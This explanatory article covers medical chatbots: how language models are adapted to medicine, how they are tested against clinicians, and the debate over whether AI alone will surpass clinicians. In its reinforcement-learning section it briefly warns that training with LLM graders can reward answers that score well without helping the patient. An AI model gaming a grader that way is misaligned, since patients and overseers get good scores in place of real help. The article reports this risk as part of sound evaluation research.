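# Medical chatbots and the prospect that clinical AI will match or exceed clinicians

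## How medical chatbots are built and compared with clinicians

Medical chatbots are programs that answer health questions in ordinary language. Patients describe symptoms to them, and clinicians use them to list possible diagnoses, look up treatments and draft notes. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply. These systems now score as well as or better than physicians on many written tests, and some researchers expect AI to match or surpass clinicians more generally. How far a test score supports that expectation depends on the test's questions and on which clinicians the chatbot was compared with.

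Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuation more probable. This process is repeated an enormous number of times. The text includes textbooks, journal articles and patient forums, so the model learns a good deal of medicine even though this training doesn't target it. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A general model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, is meant for all subjects. A medically tuned model is one that a developer has adapted to medicine through further training, search over medical sources, or instructions and supporting software.

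### Adapting a model to medicine

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sort the methods into seven routes. Three change the model's parameters, and the other four keep the parameters fixed and change what happens when someone uses the model. An example patient can show the difference. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, include an examination question about a 40-year-old woman who has had high blood calcium for a year and has recently passed a kidney stone. Suppose she types those two facts into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The most likely answer is primary hyperparathyroidism, in which a gland in the neck releases too much parathyroid hormone and raises blood calcium. But she has not mentioned whether anyone measured the hormone.

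Further training on medical text (continued pretraining) repeats next-word prediction on journals, textbooks or hospital records. One model, EHR-R1, was trained on 3.5 million patient records. For the woman with the kidney stone, this training strengthens the link between her two facts and parathyroid disease, and perhaps adds links to rarer conditions that produce similar blood results. It does little to teach the model how to talk to her.

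Fine-tuning does that by training the model on example questions and dialogues paired with good answers, which physicians write or, more cheaply, a stronger model generates. The reply to the woman might now name the likely cause in plain words, recommend the hormone test and list the symptoms that need urgent care. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google measured such a change in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), when they turned a general model, Flan-PaLM, into Med-PaLM with light tuning that needs only a few examples. Clinicians judged that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's long answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. The share of answers that might lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%. So few examples can hardly have added much medical knowledge, so the gain probably came from better use of what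 the model already contained. The team still rated Med-PaLM inferior to clinicians overall.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it ideal answers to copy. The model generates several replies, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may use a marking scheme written by physicians, like those in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health. A scheme for the woman's question might give points for recommending a parathyroid hormone test and for asking about calcium tablets, and deduct points for telling her that she needs no follow-up. Training produces more answers than physicians can grade, so another LLM usually applies the scheme. Ren and colleagues warn that LLM graders have their own biases and can miss subtle medical errors, in which case training would reward answers that score well without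 helping the patient.

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Software searches a collection of guidelines or papers and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The reply to the woman can then use current criteria for surgery, whatever was standard when most of the training text appeared. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight popular LLMs on 512 medical questions whose accepted answer had changed over the years, and the models did better on the older answers than on the current ones.

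A developer can also write software that calls the model several times with different instructions. One call lists diagnoses, another looks for missing facts, and a last one checks the draft. AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversations, analyses the information, drafts a reply and then improves it, always in that order. In MEDIQ, another research system, the software chooses at each turn whether to answer or ask for more information, so the woman might first see a question about her hormone test. The remaining methods are simpler. The developer can word the instructions carefully, or sample many answers to one question and take the most common.

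Commercial products mix these methods, so readers can tell little about how a chatbot works from the label "medical". Researchers disagree about whether tuning still improves on a strong general model. Most of the published evidence concerns general models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, and found that models built for biomedicine made up at most 2.6% of the mentions in any quarter.

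### The ladder of tests

Attempts to formalise diagnosis are much older than LLMs. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, applied symbolic logic and probability to physicians' reasoning. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit them with the standard the field has used since, which is whether a program can reach the correct diagnosis in a difficult case. The clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are published cases with known diagnoses, became the usual source of test cases, and successive generations of diagnostic software have attempted them.

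LLMs first drew wide attention for their scores on an easier test, the multiple-choice examination. The United States Medical Licensing Examination has three steps, from basic science to unsupervised practice, and candidates need roughly 60% to pass. In December 2022 Singhal and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of that examination, more than 17 points above the previous best. Three months later Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4, a general model with no medical tuning, on official practice material. It scored about 87%, compared with 54% to 59% for GPT-3.5. Google's later model, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% on MedQA, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). The best models have since largely mastered such questions, so the scores no longer separate them. *Medmarks* (Warner,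 Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the older examination suites as mostly saturated. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, the 61 models in that study, which ranged from small models to GPT-5.2, averaged about 24%.

A high examination score can also mislead. The text-only version of GPT-4 correctly answered 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to an image it had never received, because the wording and answer options often contained enough clues. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which GPT-4 passed the Japanese licensing examination but sometimes selected options that a doctor must never choose. They add that test questions may have been in the training text, in which case a good score partly reflects memory. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Science News (*Medical AI tools are growing, but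 are they being tested properly?*) that examinations are popular because they are the easiest medical tests to get hold of.

More realistic tests give the system less help. The examination question includes the woman's hormone result, and the candidate picks one of six mechanisms. A vignette, a written patient case for teaching or testing, has no answer options, so the system must produce its own answer. Someone has still selected the facts that matter and left out the rest, and Brodeur and colleagues concede that this may overstate how well a model would do on messy records.

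In a simulated consultation, the candidate starts without even the facts of the case. A trained actor plays the woman and mentions the hormone test only if asked, and examiners score the whole encounter. Medical schools call this an OSCE. British medical students must pass a practical assessment of clinical skills as well as a knowledge test before joining the medical register. Google's researchers tested AMIE similarly, in randomised, double-blind studies with actors and specialist physicians.

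Some studies use the records of real patients. Brodeur's team took 76 cases from a Boston emergency department and gave the model and physicians the unedited record as it stood at three points: triage, the first physician's assessment, and admission. Nobody acted on the answers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions". Carneiro noted that the task was a blinded second opinion, with no real-time decisions and no management (the choice of tests, treatment, follow-up and referral).

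A prospective study follows patients while the system is in use, with the measurements chosen beforehand. The strongest design is a randomised trial with patient outcomes, which randomly assigns patients to receive care with or without the system and counts complications, deaths or delays in treatment. Some randomised trials do not measure patient outcomes. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 practising physicians worked through five written cases, with access to GPT-4 assigned at random. This was a randomised trial of clinicians with AI, but it was also a vignette study because it used written cases instead of patients.

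Of the publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues mapped, only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials.

### Scores, blinding and agreement

In many comparisons, chatbots and clinicians give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first ten. If a system ranks the correct diagnosis first in five cases out of ten, second to tenth in three, and leaves it off the list in two, its top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 80%.

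The choice of measure can affect results more than the choice of model. On 143 of the *New England Journal* cases, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, put the right diagnosis first in 52% and had it somewhere on the list in 78.3%. When Brodeur and colleagues also counted diagnoses in the same answers that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure rose to 97.9%. A comparison with physicians also depends on which clinicians took part, how much time they had, and whether they could look things up.

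Researchers ask physicians to judge whether a diagnosis is "very close" or a treatment plan is sensible, because an answer key cannot cover these questions. In a blinded rating, the physicians do not know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer, so their opinion of AI does not affect the score. Usually two physicians rate each answer independently, and the researchers report how often the two agree.

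Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are when they give nearly everything the same mark, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two physicians each accept 50 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 88 of them, *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. If each accepts 90 answers and they still give the same verdict on 88 of the 100, they would both accept an answer by chance 81% of the time and both reject it 1% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.33.

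In the o1-preview study, two physicians agreed in their scoring of 84% of the diagnostic lists, with a kappa of 0.66, and 87% of the proposed tests, with a kappa of only 0.26. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was high for the tests because nearly all of them earned the top mark.

### Indistinguishable, equal, superior

Reports about medical AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that readers cannot tell a system's text from a clinician's, that the system performs as well as a typical clinician, and that it performs better than the best specialists. Only the third describes superhuman performance in the strict sense, and it requires the system to outperform those specialists reliably on a stated task.

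A medical chatbot's diagnostic accuracy is separate from how much it writes like a doctor. Suppose that on 100 cases a typical physician finds the diagnosis in 60 and the best specialists find it in 85. A system that finds 70 beats the typical physician but falls well short of the specialists. A system that finds 90 beats them all, yet it may write in a style that every reader recognises as a machine's. A system that finds only 40 may write so much like a doctor that nobody notices it is a machine, and its letters can be convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong.

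A system that outperforms the best specialists at one task may still do worse than a typical clinician at another. For example, it could surpass every endocrinologist at naming rare causes of high calcium from a written summary, but be worse than an average family doctor at finding out that a patient takes calcium tablets.

In the emergency department comparison, the two blinded raters answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time when asked whether a list came from a human or a machine, but they scored the o1 model's lists higher than the physicians'. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), also used the word "superhuman" in its abstract. The version published in *Science* in 2026 has a different title, and its abstract reports only that the model "outperformed physician baselines". That wording fits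 the evidence better, since the baselines were generalists, trainees and attending (fully qualified) physicians, not the leading specialist for each disease.

### The age of the tested models

Almost every published comparison tested a model weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026. The map by Bin Tareaf and colleagues ends in June 2026, before those models came out, and the studies in it were already using older models. The average gap between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months. For the median randomised trial, the gap was 21 months. Slow trials are apparently not the main cause. Of the randomised trials, 62% had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. The trials that used a current family had no longer a gap than other studies, though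 there were only 22 of them. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate LLMs in applied fields, found that the median paper tested models weaker than the best one available at the time, so medical studies that do the same are not unusual.

Older studies are therefore weak evidence of what current systems cannot do, though the successes they report probably still hold. But newer models are not better at everything. In the *Science* study, o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4 on management but was not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss.

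## Three views of where clinical AI is heading

Physicians and researchers who have read the same studies expect different things from clinical AI. Some expect AI alone to give the best care for work that consists of gathering information and making decisions. Others, including two large American medical associations, expect the best care to come from clinicians who use AI. A third group thinks nobody can know which arrangement is best until trials have followed real patients. None of the three groups wants medicine without AI. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, cites a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work.

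### AI alone

On 17 August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay entitled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. They reviewed the articles on AI in medicine published since January 2024, and their answer for the cognitive side of medicine is that it probably will. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

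1. Generative AI already equals or outperforms licensed physicians at five basic cognitive tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast while physicians who rely on it may lose their own skills.
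3. Once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together. A physician who stays in the loop to correct the AI's errors will then probably make care worse.
4. Therefore AI alone is likely to give better care on these tasks than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main evidence. For the first premise, it cites simulated consultations with Google's AMIE; a comparison of OpenAI's o3 with internists on complex cases; tests of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which must work within a budget; and a randomised trial in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Of these, only the insulin trial involved patients under treatment. For the third premise, it relies mainly on a meta-analysis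 of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI.

The third premise is surprising because it implies that a second check can reduce accuracy. Emanuel explained it to Southwick with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which would make 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases. If a physician reviewed every case and caught half of those mistakes, the review would correct five answers, but it would lower overall accuracy if the physician also wrongly overruled more than five of the 9,990 correct ones. An AI that is right 80% of the time would make 2,000 mistakes. The same physician would correct 1,000 of them, so the review would still improve accuracy as long as the physician wrongly overruled fewer than 1,000 correct answers.

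This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious. A physician who caught mainly the dangerous mistakes might be worth having even if overall accuracy fell. Many published diagnostic scores are also far below 99.9%, including o1-preview's 52% on the *New England Journal* cases. At that level, the case against review depends on physicians being bad at recognising when the AI is wrong. The authors think they are, citing research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

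The paper also compares medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. Teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers for longer, but by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams. If medicine follows the same course, AI alone will eventually outperform clinicians who use AI. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and the result of the game soon shows who played better. A medical chatbot has only the information that someone has told it or recorded, and a patient's outcome may take years to appear and have several causes.

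The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians alone did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and cases with unusual features. They also concede that LLMs still behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and that surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy require manual work that current robots cannot do alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), radiology is another exception. The authors think radiologists with AI do best there, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This is consistent with their third premise, which applies only after AI has surpassed clinicians.

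The essay gives less weight to contrary studies. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies tested older versions of ChatGPT, and it sets aside another study for leaving out the strongest models. epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones behind the essay's favourable results. Treating the two sets of results differently is more defensible than it seems, because newer models can probably match the older models' successes and may have overcome their failures. But setting aside the unfavourable studies doesn't strengthen the favourable evidence, which still comes mostly from vignettes and actors. The essay concludes that better care from AI alone "is unsettling but seems probable".

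They use "better" to mean better than the physicians in these comparisons, who were seldom the leading specialists. Vinod Khosla proposes a similar standard for approval in a piece for his investment firm, Khosla Ventures. The US Food and Drug Administration would let an AI practise medicine only once it exceeded the median physician on quality and error rates in each area. A system could pass that test without being superhuman in the strict sense.

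Both Khoslas stand to gain if physicians and regulators accept the argument. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai. Neal Khosla has written on X that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could do the core thinking in medicine better than people. But their interest is not entirely straightforward. Vinod Khosla disclosed in a later opinion piece, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, that doctors supervise the AI assistants at his son's start-up, the arrangement that the *JAMA* essay predicts will fall behind.

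The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who has often criticised conflicts of interest in medicine, was unimpressed by this objection because he thought most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He thought it clearly possible that AI will make some, perhaps many, medical decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who override it will worsen outcomes. He wrote that debates about which treatment to give in clinic tomorrow are useful, but he saw little value in arguing over what AI might do in future. That is too dismissive, since medical schools and regulators have to plan years ahead, but he is right that neither side can settle a forecast by argument.

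### Clinicians with AI

In his 2026 book on AI in health care, *A Giant Leap*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts that physicians with AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Two professional bodies take a similar position. The AMA calls the technology "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists people. The American College of Physicians (ACP) represents specialists in internal medicine. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) says that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions.

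Wachter and the associations emphasise different things, but their reasons combine into one argument:

1. A written record leaves out much that matters about a patient, and a clinician can find it by examining the patient, listening, and knowing the patient's circumstances.
2. Many medical decisions have no single correct answer, so someone has to weigh the risks against what this patient wants.
3. When care goes wrong, someone must answer for it, and software cannot.
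4. Patients have to trust their care, and trust depends on a human relationship and on a record of safe use.
5. AI gives clinicians knowledge and time without taking away any of these things. Therefore clinicians with AI will give better care than AI alone.

In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, gives an example of the first premise. More than once, something seemed wrong with a patient even though the coma score, scans and other data showed no change. Ackerson acted on the feeling each time, and believes that following the data alone would have led to a different outcome. The story makes it plausible that a person at the bedside notices things nobody has entered in the record. It doesn't establish that instinct is more reliable than data, because it leaves out the occasions when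 a similar feeling came to nothing.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Such a patient needs someone to record the heart's electrical activity, examine the chest and give drugs within minutes. The claim in the *JAMA* paper excludes physical work of that kind, so Whyte's question only partly addresses that claim. The more relevant question is who should interpret the tracing and choose the drug. Whyte argues that medicine is an art and involves more than carrying out a diagnostic test.

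Wachter illustrated the second premise well in a podcast interview, KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026). He described a new Alzheimer's drug that might cost $50,000, delay the disease by three months and carry a 1% risk of bleeding in the brain. Whether to suggest it depends on how much weight a person gives to time, money and danger, and whoever configures an AI to make the suggestion, perhaps a hospital or an insurer, has chosen those weights. Daneshvar and colleagues raise the same worry about a system that leaves out a suitable treatment because of its cost. However, this is an argument for letting the patient decide, with honest advice. It favours physicians only if they are better than a well-designed chatbot at finding out what patients want.

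The ACP returned to accountability in an ethics paper announced on 31 August (ACP, 2026). According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the paper holds that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate an individual's values over time, or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician. Few people would dispute that someone must be responsible, but that person doesn't necessarily improve the care. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on a supervising clinician moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot depend on this supervision as a failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means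 writing a justification and taking the blame if the AI was right.

Wachter's model for building trust in medical AI is the driverless car. The industry began with cruise control and automatic braking, and Waymo's cars then drove millions of miles with a person watching before the company removed the driver. A rival, Cruise, went out of business within a year of one of its cars seriously injuring a woman. Wachter fears that a well-publicised death caused by medical AI could set the field back five years, so he wants hospitals to begin with low-risk jobs such as drafting notes and summarising records. This is sensible advice about the order in which to introduce AI. But his example ends with him napping in the back of a car that has no driver, so it is a weak argument for keeping clinicians permanently.

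Another difficulty for the trust argument is a survey, cited in the ACP's new paper, in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI. That discomfort counts against clinicians using AI, but it is little evidence of whether patients would accept AI alone for a minor problem at midnight.

The fifth premise is the easiest to support from daily practice. Wachter told KevinMD that he consults OpenEvidence, a chatbot that searches the medical literature, on questions he used to save for a specialist he might meet in the hallway. He can ask it about an 82-year-old with a clot in the lung, a past stomach bleed and poor kidney function, whereas a reference work would give him only the usual dose. Such examples can show that AI helps physicians, but the *JAMA* article denies only that physicians help AI.

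The ACP's own evidence raises a problem for its position. Daneshvar and colleagues allow that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but they want to keep the physician central because incomplete or flawed data can lead to flawed output, which can then mislead a physician into a dangerous decision. They add that people rely too much on automated systems, that experts are as prone to this as beginners, and that training barely changes it. If so, the physician is a poor safeguard against flawed output. The *JAMA* article stresses the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, and a supervising clinician may well make both.

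The associations' position has also become more flexible than the phrase "supportive role" suggests. In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies meant to keep AI under physician oversight, Physicians Practice (2026) reported. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework published in August, the AMA nevertheless says it does not want to preserve every task that physicians now perform. It names five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and training the next generation. It also expects physicians to help decide which work can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology. So an AI might one day do most of a task, provided a physician remained responsible for the care. The AMA and the ACP have interests of their own, since they represent the people whose work the *JAMA*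 authors expect AI to take over.

Wachter has more doubts than his "economy class" label implies. He told KevinMD that AI will almost certainly take over a fair amount of primary care, at lower cost and with less trouble for patients. He would keep people for grave news, complex and high-stakes decisions, and leading teams, but he said he almost never says "never" any more. When the host called the bond between doctor and patient sacred, Wachter replied that this is a man-made idea, meant partly to make doctors feel important, and that patients will decide whether it holds. They might choose a less highly trained person who supplies the relationship while AI supplies the knowledge, so the need for human contact does not by itself establish a need for physicians. Prasad makes the same point about oncology. He guesses that end-of-life conversations take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week,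 and a nurse or palliative care doctor could have many of them.

A more practical objection to AI alone is that if a chatbot manages a patient's cholesterol and blood pressure, something still has to recognise when the patient needs a doctor. Wachter also worries that doctors would lose their easy appointments and see only difficult patients all day. These problems arise even if the chatbot is excellent at its own tasks, so high test scores on those tasks don't rule them out.

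Wachter and Emanuel largely agree on what to do next. They and Alon Bergman have called for a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI, similar to the one for doctors, Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported.

### Unproven until patients fare better

The cardiologist Eric Topol is hardly hostile to medical AI. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, credits it with more accurate reading of medical images, confirmed in randomised trials, and hopes that it will free doctors from the keyboard to spend more time with patients. In the same essay he writes that LLMs are not ready for broad medical use. When the *JAMA* essay appeared, he objected on X that its studies did not come from real-world medicine and that the superiority of AI "remains unproven", Southwick reported. Others have reached the same conclusion by different routes, and their shared argument is short:

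1. The best care is the care that leaves patients in the best health, by their own standards as well as their doctors'.
2. Doing better on a measurable step of care does not reliably improve patients' health.
3. Nearly all the evidence that AI outperforms physicians concerns such steps, and most of it comes from written cases or actors.
4. Therefore nobody has yet shown that AI alone gives better care, and only studies that follow real patients can show it.

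The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Ranji defends in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* by drawing on the history of efforts to improve health care. Those efforts have long used the health services researcher Avedis Donabedian's division of the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a clinic has, such as staff, equipment and organisation; process is what people do with it; and outcome is what happens to the patient. For the woman with high calcium and a kidney stone, structure includes access to a laboratory that can measure parathyroid hormone, process includes ordering the test and interpreting it correctly, and outcome is whether her calcium returns to normal and she avoids another stone.

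The five tasks in the *JAMA* essay are mostly processes. A chatbot could order the woman's test sooner than her doctor would without improving her health, because she might skip the blood test or decline surgery, or her doctor might have found the problem at the next visit anyway. Ranji argues that decades of measurement have revealed many such gaps between process and outcome. Some process measures are closely tied to patients' health, but health systems widely adopted others on weak evidence. The measures also often miss trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

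One of the five tasks is especially open to this criticism. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol discusses two research systems whose treatment plans followed clinical guidelines more closely than physicians' plans did. One was a newer version of AMIE, and the other was MIRA, which a German team built to handle emergency cases from first questions to treatment. Topol does not count closer adherence as a clear advantage. Committees write guidelines for the majority of patients, often based on expert opinion, and they cannot allow for one person's fears, finances or past experience of a drug. A score for "guideline-concordant" treatment penalises any physician who departs from a guideline, whether through carelessness or because they know the patient.

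Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia wrote the commentary that accompanied the o1-preview study in *Science*. They accept that AI can now reason through text-based cases about as well as doctors. But they write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", a line that Li quotes with approval in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. According to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), they think clinical practice also depends on physical examination, listening, social context and taking responsibility, none of which current AI can safely provide alone. They share this view with the AMA but differ from it in treating patient outcomes as the true measure of success, a standard that would apply to clinicians with AI as much as to AI alone.

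Cornelisse adds that doctors may not practise without supervision and evaluation, and that AI should meet comparable standards. The comparison is fair, but this standard is less demanding than it sounds. New doctors pass examinations and work under supervision before practising independently, but medical schools do not run randomised trials to show that each graduate improves patients' health. Emanuel similarly complained to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often physicians misdiagnose patients, only that the rate is high. If present care has never passed the test that Topol and Ranji set for AI, waiting for AI to pass it leaves patients exposed to the errors of present care. Topol himself cites an estimate that diagnostic errors permanently disable or kill nearly 800,000 Americans a year.

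A poor doctor harms only their own patients, whereas a model may advise millions of people and repeat the same mistake with all of them. Cornelisse similarly warns that algorithms can amplify problems as easily as they solve them. This difference in scale justifies asking for more evidence from a model than from a new graduate, but it doesn't determine how much more.

Topol would ideally like randomised trials with three groups of patients: one treated by AI from start to finish, one by clinicians only, and one by both together. He doubts that they will happen soon, because they would be large and hard to fund and the models keep changing. Randomised trials already lag well behind the newest models, and by the time one this large finished, the systems it tested would probably be out of use. It could still show whether the advantages seen in simulations carry over to patients at all.

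Emanuel agrees that researchers need to test AI in real clinics, and says unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment prevent it. His disagreement with Topol is therefore narrower than it first appears, because the *JAMA* essay is a forecast, and an outcome can be probable before it is proven. The views differ more on what to do in the meantime. Emanuel wants health systems to plan now for AI that works alone, while Ranji wants comparisons of outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces anyone.

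### The questions that divide them

Part of the dispute is about values. Legislators and courts will have to decide who answers for an AI's mistakes, and no accuracy score can tell them. Most of the rest depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

1. Does AI keep its lead when it has to get the facts from real patients and untidy records? If it does, the *JAMA* authors lose the most damaging caveat to their case. If its accuracy drops sharply, the clinician who finds out what is wrong and enters it in the record has been doing an essential part of the work, as Wachter and the associations maintain.

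2. Do better diagnoses and plans make patients healthier? Topol, Ranji, Hopkins and Cornelisse would have to give way to a good trial in which patients treated by AI alone fared better. Repeated trials with no benefit would hurt the *JAMA* authors most, but they would also undermine the associations' hopes for AI as an assistant.

3. Does a clinician who reviews the AI's output correct more harm than he or she causes? Evidence that review helps even where AI is the stronger party would refute the *JAMA* authors' third premise. If review kept lowering the quality of care, including in real clinics and with trained reviewers, the AMA and the ACP could still appeal to accountability and trust, but no longer to safety.

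4. How bad are the AI's mistakes when it makes them? A system with a higher average score could still do more damage than a physician if its rare errors were dangerous ones. That would strengthen the case for supervision, provided the supervisors could spot those errors. If AI makes fewer dangerous errors as well as fewer errors overall, the main safety argument for a human check becomes much weaker.

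5. How much does adapting a model to medicine add? The *JAMA* authors believe that many studies understate AI because they tested models without instructions suited to the task. A large gain from adaptation would support them. If strong general models do just as well without it, that excuse for poor results disappears, although the good results stand.

6. Can patients tell a chatbot from a clinician, and does it change what they do? The AMA's argument from human connection would be in trouble if patients confided in a chatbot as freely as in a doctor and followed its advice as often, knowing what it was. If they held back symptoms or abandoned treatment because no person was involved, AI alone could lose in practice much of what it gains in accuracy.

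## Whether medical tuning beats a strong general model

Doctors and hospitals can choose between chatbots built for medicine and general models that anyone can use. How much better the medical chatbots perform is also relevant to the complaint in *JAMA* that studies understate AI's abilities when they test models without suitable instructions.

The main argument for specialised tools is that their developers can control the sources. A general model answers from its training or from the open web, whereas the developer of a medical product can restrict its searches to journals and guidelines, favour a particular country's guidelines, and attach a reference to each claim so that a doctor can check it. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, says he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from the strongest general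 models, partly because of its references and a layout designed for clinicians. Another argument is privacy, because a hospital can run a small model on its own computers and keep patients' records within its network. Small models also have more medicine left to learn than large ones, so tuning can help them more.

However, general models have improved quickly, including in medical knowledge, as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that once general models are large enough to take in data from specialist fields, they often outperform smaller models built for one field. Developers also replace general models more often than specialised ones, so a model tuned for medicine this year may perform worse than next year's untuned general model.

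### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

The most prominent test of this question came from researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the latter a chatbot from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference work. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and an additional test. The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies, shows how much the study changed.

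Both versions used 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 single-message prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench. In the revised version, a panel of three general models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. The general models being tested scored higher on both tests, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score.

For the new test, the team took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's privacy-compliant version of GPT during ordinary work. Twelve American physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them. Three of them rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, as a baseline that any doctor can use for free.

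| System | Type | Mean rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Medical product | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Medical product | 3.17 |

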